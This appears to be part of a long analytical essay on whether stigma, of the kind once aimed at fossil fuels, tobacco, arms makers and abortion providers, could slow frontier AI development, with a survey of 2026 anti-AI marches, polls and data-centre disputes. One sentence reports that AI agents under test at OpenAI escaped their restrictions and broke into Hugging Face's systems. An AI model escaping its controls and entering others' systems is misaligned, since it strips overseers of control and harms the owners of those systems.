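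Part of the climate movement set out to create stigma. In 2012 the campaign group 350.org began asking universities, churches and pension funds to divest from fossil fuel companies on moral grounds, which meant making no new investments and selling existing ones within five years. Ferns, Lambert and Günther (2021), in *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism*, studied the campaigners' language and found two main comparisons. Activists likened themselves to the opponents of apartheid, which gave them a sense of moral purpose. They also likened oil companies to tobacco companies, to tell a wider public that oil belonged with an industry already in disgrace. The divestment campaign began two years before the New York march, so the march may have spread the stigma but did not start it.

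By May 2020, 1,195 institutions with combined assets of $14.14 trillion had promised to divest at least partly from fossil fuels, according to *Divestment*, a report by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers for the University of Cambridge. That total counts everything the institutions owned, most of which had nothing to do with fossil fuels. Cambridge was on the list because it had ruled out coal and tar sands, although 2.8% of its endowment fund was still in fossil fuel companies. Its investment office estimated that selling the rest would cost about £40 million a year, because the university would have to give up the outside fund managers who had been beating the market.

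### A forecast from 2013

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), written near the start of the campaign, predicted that divestment would do little direct financial harm. University endowments and public pension funds held about $12 trillion, of which at most $240 billion to $600 billion was in oil and gas shares, and other investors would quickly buy whatever these funds sold. Earlier campaigns suggested that most funds would not sell anyway. After three decades of pressure, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely funds and organizations had ever substantially divested from tobacco shares.

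They thought stigma was a much larger threat. It could scare off suppliers, recruits and customers, and above all it could lead to new laws, as almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed had done. Even the expectation of a carbon tax would make future profits less certain, so investors with no moral objection would pay less for the shares. They gave the example of Rosneft, a Russian oil company with a reputation for poor governance, which produced slightly more oil than ExxonMobil but was worth $88 billion to ExxonMobil's $407 billion. (The Russian state controls Rosneft, so the gap reflects much more than stigma.) They expected coal to suffer most, because coal companies were smaller and their shares harder to sell, but they did not expect stigma to threaten the survival of the fossil fuel industry.

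The first half of the forecast has held up well. The world's 65 largest banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to Terra Daily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*. Only 26 of the 65 cut their funding. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had pledged to align their lending with climate targets, shut down in October 2025. Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs dropped their bans on financing coal and Arctic drilling and now judge each case separately.

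Large harm from stigma is harder to find. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, and oil production rose by 3.5%. Demand for coal, supposedly the fuel most exposed to stigma, rose by only 0.7%, about half as fast as demand for oil. These are Energy Institute figures quoted in the Institute for Energy Research's *Heavily Biased "Statistical Review of World Energy" Can't Hide the Fact*, a commentary sympathetic to fossil fuels. Even so, allAfrica reports that the International Energy Agency expected coal demand to reach a record 8.8 billion tonnes that year. China burns more coal than the rest of the world combined, and a campaign that began on American campuses has little influence there. Britain, by contrast, closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, though carbon taxes and cheap gas were major causes.

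The banks' lending also varies by region. Banking on Business as Usual (2026), an analysis by campaigners, finds that between 2021 and 2025 the 65 banks put 59 cents into sustainable power for every dollar they put into fossil fuels, while European banks put about a dollar into sustainable power for every dollar they put into fossil fuels. Stigma may be part of the reason, but European governments also have stricter climate policies.

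Fossil fuel use may now be close to its peak. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a summary of the International Energy Agency's latest outlook, reports that global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025, although the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming. The agency's head says the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which has disrupted energy supplies, has sped up the switch to electricity. Countries that import oil want to depend on it less, and they can now buy cheap solar panels and electric cars. They would have these reasons to switch even if there were no stigma against oil companies.

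Production might have grown faster without the campaign, though we can't know. The movement may also have helped win subsidies that made solar power cheap. But after more than a decade of divestment and some of the largest marches in history, the industry still has no trouble raising money.

### Why selling shares changes so little

Suppose a share in an oil company pays $8 a year and investors want a return of 8%, so the share trades at $100. A university sells its shares because it objects to oil. A buyer with no such objection will take them at a very small discount, because the same $8 a year is a slightly better deal at $99.90. The company loses nothing directly, since the money passes from one investor to another. It is harmed only if the price stays lower, because it would then raise less from any new shares it issued, which means its cost of capital would have risen.

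Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, show that the lasting effect depends mainly on three numbers: the fraction of capital whose owners refuse to invest (*f*), the targeted firms' share of the economy (*s*), and the correlation between the targeted shares and the rest of the market (*ρ*). In a simplified version, in which all investors are equally cautious and the targeted shares are as volatile as the market, the three combine as

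*rise in required return = market risk premium × s × (1 − ρ²) × f ÷ (1 − f)*

The market risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of something safe. The last part, *f ÷ (1 − f)*, is how much more of the targeted shares each remaining investor has to hold. If half of all investors leave, the rest must double their holdings. They want a higher return for holding so much in one industry, but only slightly higher, because shares tend to rise and fall together, which keeps the extra risk small.

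The table applies this to the $100 share, with a risk premium of 6%, targeted firms that make up 10% of the market, and a correlation of 0.8.

| Investors who refuse to hold the share | Rise in required return (percentage points) | New share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | $99.94 |
| 20% | 0.05 | $99.33 |
| 50% | 0.22 | $97.37 |
| 80% | 0.86 | $90.25 |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestment has too little effect on the cost of capital to change what companies build. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that only about 2% of American stock market wealth was in socially conscious investments when they wrote. Divestment also replaces an owner who cares about the harm with one who probably doesn't. They think investors would achieve more by keeping their shares, or buying more, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that they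 advise pressing managers for change from the inside.

Evidence from older stigmatized industries suggests a much larger effect. Hong and Kacperczyk's *The price of sin* (2009) studied "sin stocks", shares in companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Pension plans and other institutions that have to worry about appearances held fewer of them than mutual funds and hedge funds did, and fewer analysts followed them. According to NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*, these shares returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shares in comparable companies between 1926 and 2006, after allowing for risk. If stigma caused that whole difference by raising the return investors wanted from 8% to 10.5%, the $100 share would trade at about $76.

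The two results may be compatible. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the effect a small group of conscientious investors can have today, whereas the norm against sin stocks may have put off a much larger share of investors for decades. But later researchers have questioned whether the norm explains the extra return. Tobacco companies spent years under threat of ruinous lawsuits, and investors would want a higher return for that risk whatever they thought of smoking.

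A high cost of capital also hurts only companies that need outside money. A cigarette maker that pays for its factories out of profits can ignore a low share price, but some AI developers spend more than they earn and have to keep raising money from investors.

Lenders may be a better target than shareholders. Quigley and her co-authors point out that most new finance for fossil fuels comes from bank loans and bonds, and that at least one study suggests divestment may raise the cost of borrowing. Ansar and colleagues had argued similarly that a few large banks handle much of the lending, while anyone can buy a share. If those banks all refused to lend, a risky project might not go ahead. So far they haven't, and the end of their alliance suggests such agreements are hard to sustain while the lending is profitable.

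Investors can also drop their objections quickly. Many European funds used to exclude arms makers, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Europeans began to think they might need weapons. The finance chief of BAE Systems, a British arms company, told IR Magazine that investors had become "far more constructive" (*Leaving purgatory*, 2024). The Toda Peace Institute describes how the industry, the European Commission and the financial sector have weakened the rules that kept weapons out of sustainable funds since the invasion.

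### Higher pay for work that people think immoral

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that actors and opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because performing for money was considered disgraceful. He predicted that if the public lost that prejudice, more people would take up the work and the pay would fall. Smith's reasoning implies that a stigmatized employer can still hire but must pay more.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested this in Switzerland. They asked students, and later a broadly representative sample of Swiss adults, to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with official data on tens of thousands of workers. They expected people to find industries such as tobacco wholesaling, weapons manufacturing and credit granting immoral. After adjusting for differences in workers, jobs and industries, they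 found that each one-standard-deviation rise in perceived immorality went with 7% to 15% higher pay, depending on the industries and raters used.

Surveys can't record every difference between industries, so the three researchers also created a labour market in the laboratory. Volunteers competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client who had to choose one of ten options. In the neutral version, they recommended an option that benefited both the client and a UNICEF malaria fund. In the immoral version, they recommended the only option that paid the client nothing and took a child's treatment away from the fund, while claiming it was the best. Everyone in the market saw photographs of those who took the jobs. Wages settled higher for the immoral work, although both jobs required the same effort.

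An earlier game had measured how willing each volunteer was to lie for money at someone else's expense. The more willing ones got more of the jobs, but only when the work was immoral. In a second experiment, the number of people hired was fixed, so refusing a job prevented no harm, and those who accepted could pay to reduce the harm they did. Someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and reduced the harm. Conscientious volunteers still tended to stay away, which suggests that they wanted no part in the work even if they could make it less harmful.

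This is some of the best evidence for step 4, because it shows people giving up money to avoid a taint. It also shows the limits of that step. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a person accepts a job if

*wage − effort − (aversion to immoral work × immorality of the job) ≥ value of the next-best option*

and the wage has to satisfy only the last person the employer needs. Suppose 1,000 people can do a job and an employer needs 100 of them. If 300 don't care what others think of it, the employer can fill every post without paying extra, even if the other 700 are appalled. The employer has to pay a premium only when it runs out of people who don't mind. A small industry with a few thousand specialists could therefore be widely despised and fully staffed.

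Even when there is a wage premium, a rich company can usually afford it. If pay makes up a fifth of a company's costs, a 10% premium raises its total costs by 2%. Stigma might hurt the company more by changing who works there. If conscientious people leave, those who remain may worry less about harm, which nobody who fears careless AI developers would want. Yet in the second experiment, people in the immoral job chose to pay to reduce harm more often than people in a matching "moral" job chose to pay to do extra good, so those who accept such work are not necessarily indifferent to its effects.

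There is less evidence from real recruiting. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have told shareholders that their image makes it harder to hire. Facebook reportedly struggled to attract top graduates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users without their consent. But Facebook's workforce still roughly doubled over the next three years.

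Enrolment on American petroleum engineering courses fell by roughly three-quarters between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s. The figures don't separate students who avoided oil because of stigma from those who avoided it because the industry was shrinking. Climate activists claim credit for the fall, and some students say they don't want to work in oil, but the oil price also collapsed in 2014 and companies laid off thousands of engineers. Enrolment had also fallen after the price crash of the 1980s, when few people worried about the climate.

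### Dow and napalm

Dow Chemical began supplying the American military in 1965 with napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to skin as it burns. Most Americans knew the company, if at all, for its plastic kitchen wrap until photographs of burned Vietnamese children linked it to napalm. Students across the country began to protest when Dow's recruiters visited. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police with clubs cleared a sit-in outside the interview rooms, and dozens of people needed hospital treatment.

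The campaign resembled one that critics of AI might run, since it took place on campuses and aimed at the young scientists Dow wanted to hire. Napalm made up well under 1% of Dow's sales, so the company could have dropped it at almost no cost. But managers decided that their first obligation was to the government, and Dow kept making napalm and sending recruiters. It stopped making napalm in 1969, when it lost the contract to American Electric. Outsiders couldn't tell how hard Dow had tried to keep the contract.

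The protests led people to associate Dow with napalm for a generation, and in the 1980s the company ran a large advertising campaign to improve its image. But there is little sign that it ever ran short of chemists. The military didn't run short of napalm either, because it could buy it from a company few students had heard of.

### Why mixed companies leave and specialists stay

Unlike Dow, arms makers have often given in. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that an arms maker was more likely to sell off arms business after the media attacked it. Attacks on its competitors had a similar but smaller effect, which increased when the competitors made the same kind of weapon. A company in an ordinary industry might answer its critics with a publicity campaign, but an arms maker with other lines of business would rather not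 remind the public that it makes arms. It quietly sells the unit instead, and the factory usually keeps running under its new owner.

Abortion in the United States shows how stigma can lead established providers to leave a field over several decades. The Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973, but many Americans continued to think it deeply wrong. *Category Evolution under Conditions of Stigma* (Augustine and Piazza, 2021) uses archives, clinic records and interviews to trace who provided it. At first, general hospitals did. In New York, which had legalized abortion in 1970, they performed about 90% of the 215,500 abortions in the first year. Nationally, the number of hospitals offering abortions peaked at 1,695 in 1976 and had fallen to 703 by 1996, when hospitals performed only 7% of abortions and specialist clinics performed most of the rest.

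Hospitals stopped performing abortions partly because outsiders pressured them. The University of Arizona's medical centre stopped in 1974 as part of a deal with state legislators, who provided $5.5 million to renovate the university's football stadium. A private hospital in Illinois stopped after "a lot of comments from the community".

Some hospitals' own staff objected to abortions too. A public hospital in Fort Worth, Texas, stopped offering elective abortions because most of its nurses refused to assist. In Hawaii, nurses' friends jokingly called them abortionists. Stigma worked here through colleagues and friends, much as assumed in step 4. A hospital needs the cooperation of many people who joined it to do other work, while a clinic can choose to hire only people who believe in what it does. Once clinics existed, doctors could also avoid the argument by sending patients there.

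Supporters of abortion also had reasons to want separate clinics. Feminist groups distrusted hospitals run by men, and one national campaign group fought a proposal to restrict abortions in New York to hospitals, fearing that hospitals would charge high prices and show patients little sympathy. Stigma was therefore not the only cause of the separation, but it helped to maintain it. Many clinics had offered other kinds of health care, and patients seeking that care went elsewhere as protests grew. Protesters could guess why a woman was entering a clinic, whereas anyone entering a hospital might be visiting a relative. Some opponents turned to violence against clinics and their doctors.

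The number of abortions rose from about 1.2 million in 1976 to about 1.6 million in 1990, even as the hospitals withdrew. Opponents had driven out most of the respectable general institutions, but clinics took over the work, run by people who were committed to it and had no other business to protect. The clinics were easier targets for protesters and legislators than a thousand hospitals would have been, and much of the later decline in access came through state laws.

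These cases, and the utilities that cancelled reactors more readily when they had other power plants, suggest that **stigma tends to drive out mixed companies and concentrate the activity in specialists**. Mixed companies have more to lose because they have other customers and staff, whereas everyone who objects has already left the specialists.

The pattern has exceptions. Augustine and Piazza note that most arms makers also have civilian businesses, and that Philip Morris used its cigarette profits to buy other businesses, partly to dilute the stigma. In the United States, alcohol moved from specialist liquor shops into supermarkets as attitudes softened. A company with several businesses seems most likely to leave a stigmatized one when it brings in little money, the company's own staff object, and someone else is ready to take it over. If the business is very profitable, the company has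 good reason to keep it. For a company like Google, the decision would depend on whether its managers saw frontier AI as one product among many or as the basis of all the others.

### How tobacco lost its respectability

Campaigners cite tobacco more often than any other industry as proof that stigma works. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and around 11% did in the early 2020s, and many people would now hesitate to tell a new acquaintance that they sell cigarettes. No march comparable to the climate marches caused these changes.

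Medical evidence against smoking came first. By the early 1960s, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers for years and compared how many in each group died of lung cancer. In 1964, the US Surgeon General's report made it official that smoking causes lung cancer. Nearly everyone knew a smoker, and in time many people knew one who had died. In the 1980s, evidence that smoke also harmed bystanders gave non-smokers a reason to object and governments a reason to act.

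Smoking bans on aircraft and in offices, restaurants and bars then changed everyday behaviour. A smoker who has to stand outside is visibly doing something others won't put up with, and a child who never sees anyone smoke indoors grows up with a different idea of what is normal. Taxes also made smoking expensive. These laws enforced the new norm every day, which no demonstration could have done.

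Investors mostly sold their tobacco holdings after legal pressure on the industry had grown. Harvard sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments in 1990, citing the dangers of smoking and the marketing of cigarettes to teenagers, but several American public pension funds waited until the middle of the decade. Ansar and colleagues attribute the pension funds' sales partly to the Food and Drug Administration's move towards regulating tobacco, which made future profits uncertain. Around the same time, Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The lawsuits revealed internal documents showing that companies had known about the dangers of smoking and denied them. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

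Activists helped at every stage by lobbying for the bans, publicizing the documents and pressing universities to sell. But they could point to a proven harm, and they could use courts and legislatures to impose costs that disapproval alone had not. Opponents of frontier AI can't yet point to deaths from the catastrophe they fear most, and if they are right, that proof would come too late to prevent it.

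Stigma helped persuade millions of people not to smoke, but the largest tobacco companies kept making cigarettes. Tobacco companies raised their prices, sold more cigarettes in poorer countries and remained very profitable.

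## Protest and disapproval of AI so far

Organized street protest against frontier AI began only in 2023, whereas cigarettes became disreputable over several decades. Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest that year, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). In May 2024, about 20 people protested outside a British government department (ReadWrite, *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold*, 2024). Crowds have since grown to hundreds, and polls show that far more people share some of the protesters' worries.

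### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike against the race to build superintelligent AI. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside DeepMind's London office. Waite interviewed protesters there for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (2025). According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and decided that protesters should pressure a company by coming back every day.

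Trazzi later led marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. The table lists the main 2026 marches in San Francisco and London.

| Date | Place and organizer | Main demand | Reported crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Each company should commit to a pause if the others do | Nearly 200 |
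| 11 July | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | The same | Over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | A pause, a treaty and a local "state of emergency" | About two dozen to "dozens" |
| 21 November | London, PauseAI UK | A pause and tighter regulation | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London, Pull the Plug | Regulation led by the public and a halt to new data centres | "Hundreds" |

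Crowd estimates for the same march can differ widely. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* put the February crowd at 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, saw about 100 people at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands", which no other report supports. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, considers even 300 very uncertain, because the crowd grew too big for anyone to see all at once.

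Financial Express (2026) put the July march at about 400 people, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cited the San Francisco Chronicle for just over 200. The novelist Robin Sloan, who was there, estimated the "low hundreds" (Sloan, in *Stop AI march*). The November march matters most because it may have been the largest. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of people, and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000.

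Even 1,000 people is a small crowd compared with the marches in the earlier cases. About 2,000 people demonstrated at the Seabrook nuclear plant in 1977, about a million marched for disarmament in New York in 1982, and more than 300,000 marched there for the climate in 2014. Other causes still draw large crowds in London. In May 2026, tens of thousands joined a far-right rally against immigration, as Camino Gonzalez reported in *UK far-right group stages anti-immigration protest in London* (2026).

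The London marches are probably growing, but it is hard to say how fast. If PauseAI UK's protests doubled every seven months, as the group roughly estimates, February's 300 marchers would have grown to about 710 by 21 November. "Hundreds" could describe a crowd of 400, well below that figure, or 1,000, well above it. Pull the Plug also brought many of the February marchers, so PauseAI's own following may have grown faster than total turnout.

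Turnout also depends heavily on the organizers' efforts and on personal connections. In *one year of pauseai uk*, Miller writes that a February 2025 protest was unusually small because he had been too busy to put much work into it. An organizer of the March event in San Francisco concludes in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that, despite the flyers, virtually everyone came because they knew somebody else who was going. A small march may therefore reflect the size of the organizers' social circle more than the number of people in the city who object to AI.

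About two dozen protesters joined the September march in San Francisco, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. That was far fewer than in July, even though AI risk was widely covered in the news and PauseAI was gaining volunteers faster than ever. The July march was on a Saturday, while the September march was on a Thursday morning.

### Who comes, and whether they want the same thing

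The marchers worry about more than extinction. At the February march, Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything". Others talked about data centres and water. A computing graduate doubted that current systems could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed at how quickly they were improving. The July crowd included students, longtime San Francisco residents and people who worked in AI.

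PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized the February march together. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and it focuses on harms AI is already causing. It has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report from October 2026.

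The two groups represent camps that have often been hostile to each other. One worries about extinction and the other about present harms, and each has tended to see the other's concern as a distraction. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the February crowd that they disagreed about a lot but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Lurken likewise saw no need to choose between the two concerns.

One marcher who had come because of extinction risk thought most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies, and was reluctant to march with similar partners again. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that a broad alliance would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstood the problem, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. The writer Anton Leicht fears such a movement would end up demanding bad policies.

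Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate the public. She points out that groups in the climate movement have very different methods and concerns but all want to limit warming. She is less sure that critics of AI could agree on one goal. Such agreement seems the most important condition for a broad movement, since Wouters and Walgrave found that politicians respond to unity as well as numbers.

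By the end of 2026, the two groups were leading separate marches two weeks apart. In November, marchers told a reporter that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and one called for an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems, according to Yeni Şafak. The December march had more than 30 partner organizations, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Its organizers complained about copyright, lost jobs, misinformation and environmental damage. A bookkeeper on the march told ETV Bharat that AI was taking jobs and farmland while the people at the top got rich.

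The December coalition was broad, but drew mainly from the political left. Pull The Plug's sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. These groups can supply experienced organizers, but they may also make objecting to AI look like a left-wing position. That would hurt the movement if opinion about AI worked like the game in which switching stopped spreading once the options had party labels. PauseAI tries to avoid this association by staying strictly non-partisan.

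Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) object in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that "AI" covers so many unrelated technologies that a protest against all of it has no clear target. They add that treating AI as a single powerful force helps the companies by making their products seem more capable and distracting from the people responsible for them. This could make it harder to stigmatize developers. But a vague label has not always prevented stigma. The word "nuclear" was enough to stigmatize fusion, and most Europeans who rejected GM food could not have explained how its makers altered the genes.

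### Attacks and the movement's response

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Reichstadter and another former member wanted to use civil disobedience, so in 2024 they started their own group, Stop AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Reichstadter's co-founder had threatened to murder people at its offices. The co-founder had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group says it removed both founders that year.

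In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and Stop AI told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. That same month someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre, and in September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

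Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who is critical of both groups, told Goldman that constant warnings of extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks that it's wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of peaceful groups, and that ignoring public concerns could drive more people to extremes. There have been too few incidents to tell which of them is right. Either way, the attacks make it easier for companies to present their critics as dangerous.

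The movement also disagrees about nonviolent disruption. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. Pull the Plug interrupts industry events, and a video of one member haranguing a London conference from a chair received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets companies call protesters criminals. But the video reached far more people than most of the marches did, which is why disruption still tempts activists.

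### Opposition that protest did not cause

Disapproval of AI is much more common than the size of the marches suggests. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. A September Quinnipiac poll it discussed found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

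Protest probably caused little of the public's disapproval of AI. The British public was already becoming warier of AI when PauseAI's protests drew a few dozen people at most. The share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 survey to 72% in its next one. In mid-2025, researchers at Social Change Lab wrote in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, that no mass movement against AI existed. They thought people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that there had been no trigger event.

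Events in 2026 changed that. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. (Foot wrote of tens of thousands of new sign-ups, but that figure may include people who only added their names to the campaign.)

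PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so some volunteers may have joined because of them. Still, the surge followed the news much more closely than it followed any march. PauseAI UK expected this. It says its growth comes mainly from progress in AI, and thinks its job is to organize people who are already worried. Trazzi also thinks much of the public already agrees and mainly needs to hear that it has a say.

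The same caution applies when company leaders move towards the protesters' position. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 interview that he thought he would support a pause if everyone else did, and marchers began quoting him. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed slowing the AI race, as Barmann noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline* (2026). He did so about five days before the San Francisco march, which drew two dozen people, and amid alarm over Coxon's resignation. The alarm seems more likely than the march to have influenced him.

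Protest may still have affected what people think others believe, which polls about AI don't measure. The experiments on crowds and tactics described earlier were mostly about other causes, such as animal rights and the climate, so they are only indirect evidence. Researchers could test this directly by showing people news reports of AI marches of different sizes and then asking how many of their neighbours they think object to AI. They could also compare survey answers from just before and just after a real march, as Brehm and Gruhl did for climate protests in Germany.

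### Signs of stigma

Signs of stigma, as opposed to disapproval, are so far few and ambiguous.

Students booed several speakers who promoted AI at American graduation ceremonies in 2026, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Booing is closer to stigma than a poll answer, because it is a public rebuke and everyone present can hear how many others join in. But according to Financial Express, students also booed Gloria Caulfield, an executive at a property developer. She doesn't build AI, so they were probably reacting to the message that AI is inevitable, just as many of them were about to look for work.

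Some protesters want to make AI jobs less attractive. Clawde's *I read about an anti-AI protest. Here's what I think* quotes a line from MIT Technology Review's report on the February march that describes the aim of showing that working in AI is "a terrible job". In September the San Francisco marchers urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Coxon had already left, but out of alarm about the technology, and one resignation can't show that a company is losing its appeal. A fall in the share of candidates who accept job offers would be much better evidence.

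The protest movement also overlaps with the AI industry. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who joined the July march, was on a fellowship whose graduates often go on to companies such as Anthropic. Researchers like her might persuade their peers more easily than strangers could. But if people who worry about AI still see these companies as places to work on safety, working there has not become shameful. Pull the Plug's funder works in the AI industry and remains anonymous. The reason isn't public, but it may be that opposing AI is still more embarrassing within the industry than building it.

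The marchers portrayed some executives as villains, with chants against Altman and Amodei in July and giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in December, but the business world had not begun to avoid them. The September protest took place outside Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to San Francisco and had Altman, Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among its speakers.

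OpenAI faced a stronger public reaction in early 2026, when it agreed to supply AI to the American military. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a public relations crisis, after which OpenAI reportedly went back to the Pentagon to ask for more safeguards. But people were objecting to surveillance and autonomous weapons, so OpenAI could try to satisfy them by changing a contract, without having to stop training larger models.

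Customers and investors show even less sign of staying away. More than a billion people use AI. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so its suppliers are still willing to deal with it. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing in September, and its revenue growth reportedly stalled in the autumn, but competition and market conditions could explain both without any stigma.

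### Blocked data centres

Opponents of AI have had their clearest successes against data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix cite polls in which most Americans oppose building more of them, and list temporary halts to construction in San Francisco, New York State, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland's supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000. About 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital over data centres in early 2026, as many as marched against the AI companies in San Francisco that March.

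A data centre gives people something nearby to object to, and a local council or state government can refuse permission for it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and found that the outcome depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and whether the organization had a workable alternative. Activists blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri, British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and Google employees got the company to drop Maven, a military project. The study found that victories were often partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases, so their study can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

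Extinction is a much less tangible harm, and a company that exists to build frontier AI has no obvious alternative. Opposition to data centres also doesn't need stigma. A farmer who objects to a data centre because of the water and electricity it uses might object just as strongly to a bottling plant. These campaigns can raise developers' costs, which is part of step 4, but mostly without the shame that is supposed to raise them.

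### Which of the five steps have happened

Step 1 has happened only in part. The marches are still small, and polls are far better evidence than the marches that many people share the marchers' concerns. Step 2 remains unproven. Concern is rising, but that doesn't show that anyone who saw a march changed their view of what other people think.

Disapproval is common enough for step 3 to be possible, and the booing suggests that praising AI can be embarrassing before some audiences. There is little sign yet that people look down on those who build it. At step 4, developers have lost some building sites and at least one researcher, but they still have plenty of customers and capital. Step 5 has not happened, since the leading companies are still training and releasing more capable systems.

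## Whether stigma would slow AI or only move it

Even if the first four steps succeeded, and frontier AI companies struggled to hire and raise money because so many people found the work shameful, dangerous development could continue at much the same speed. Careful staff might leave while careless ones stayed. The work might move to another country or a military laboratory. Or the public might turn against chatbots and fake videos while the largest training runs went ahead.

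### Who leaves and who stays

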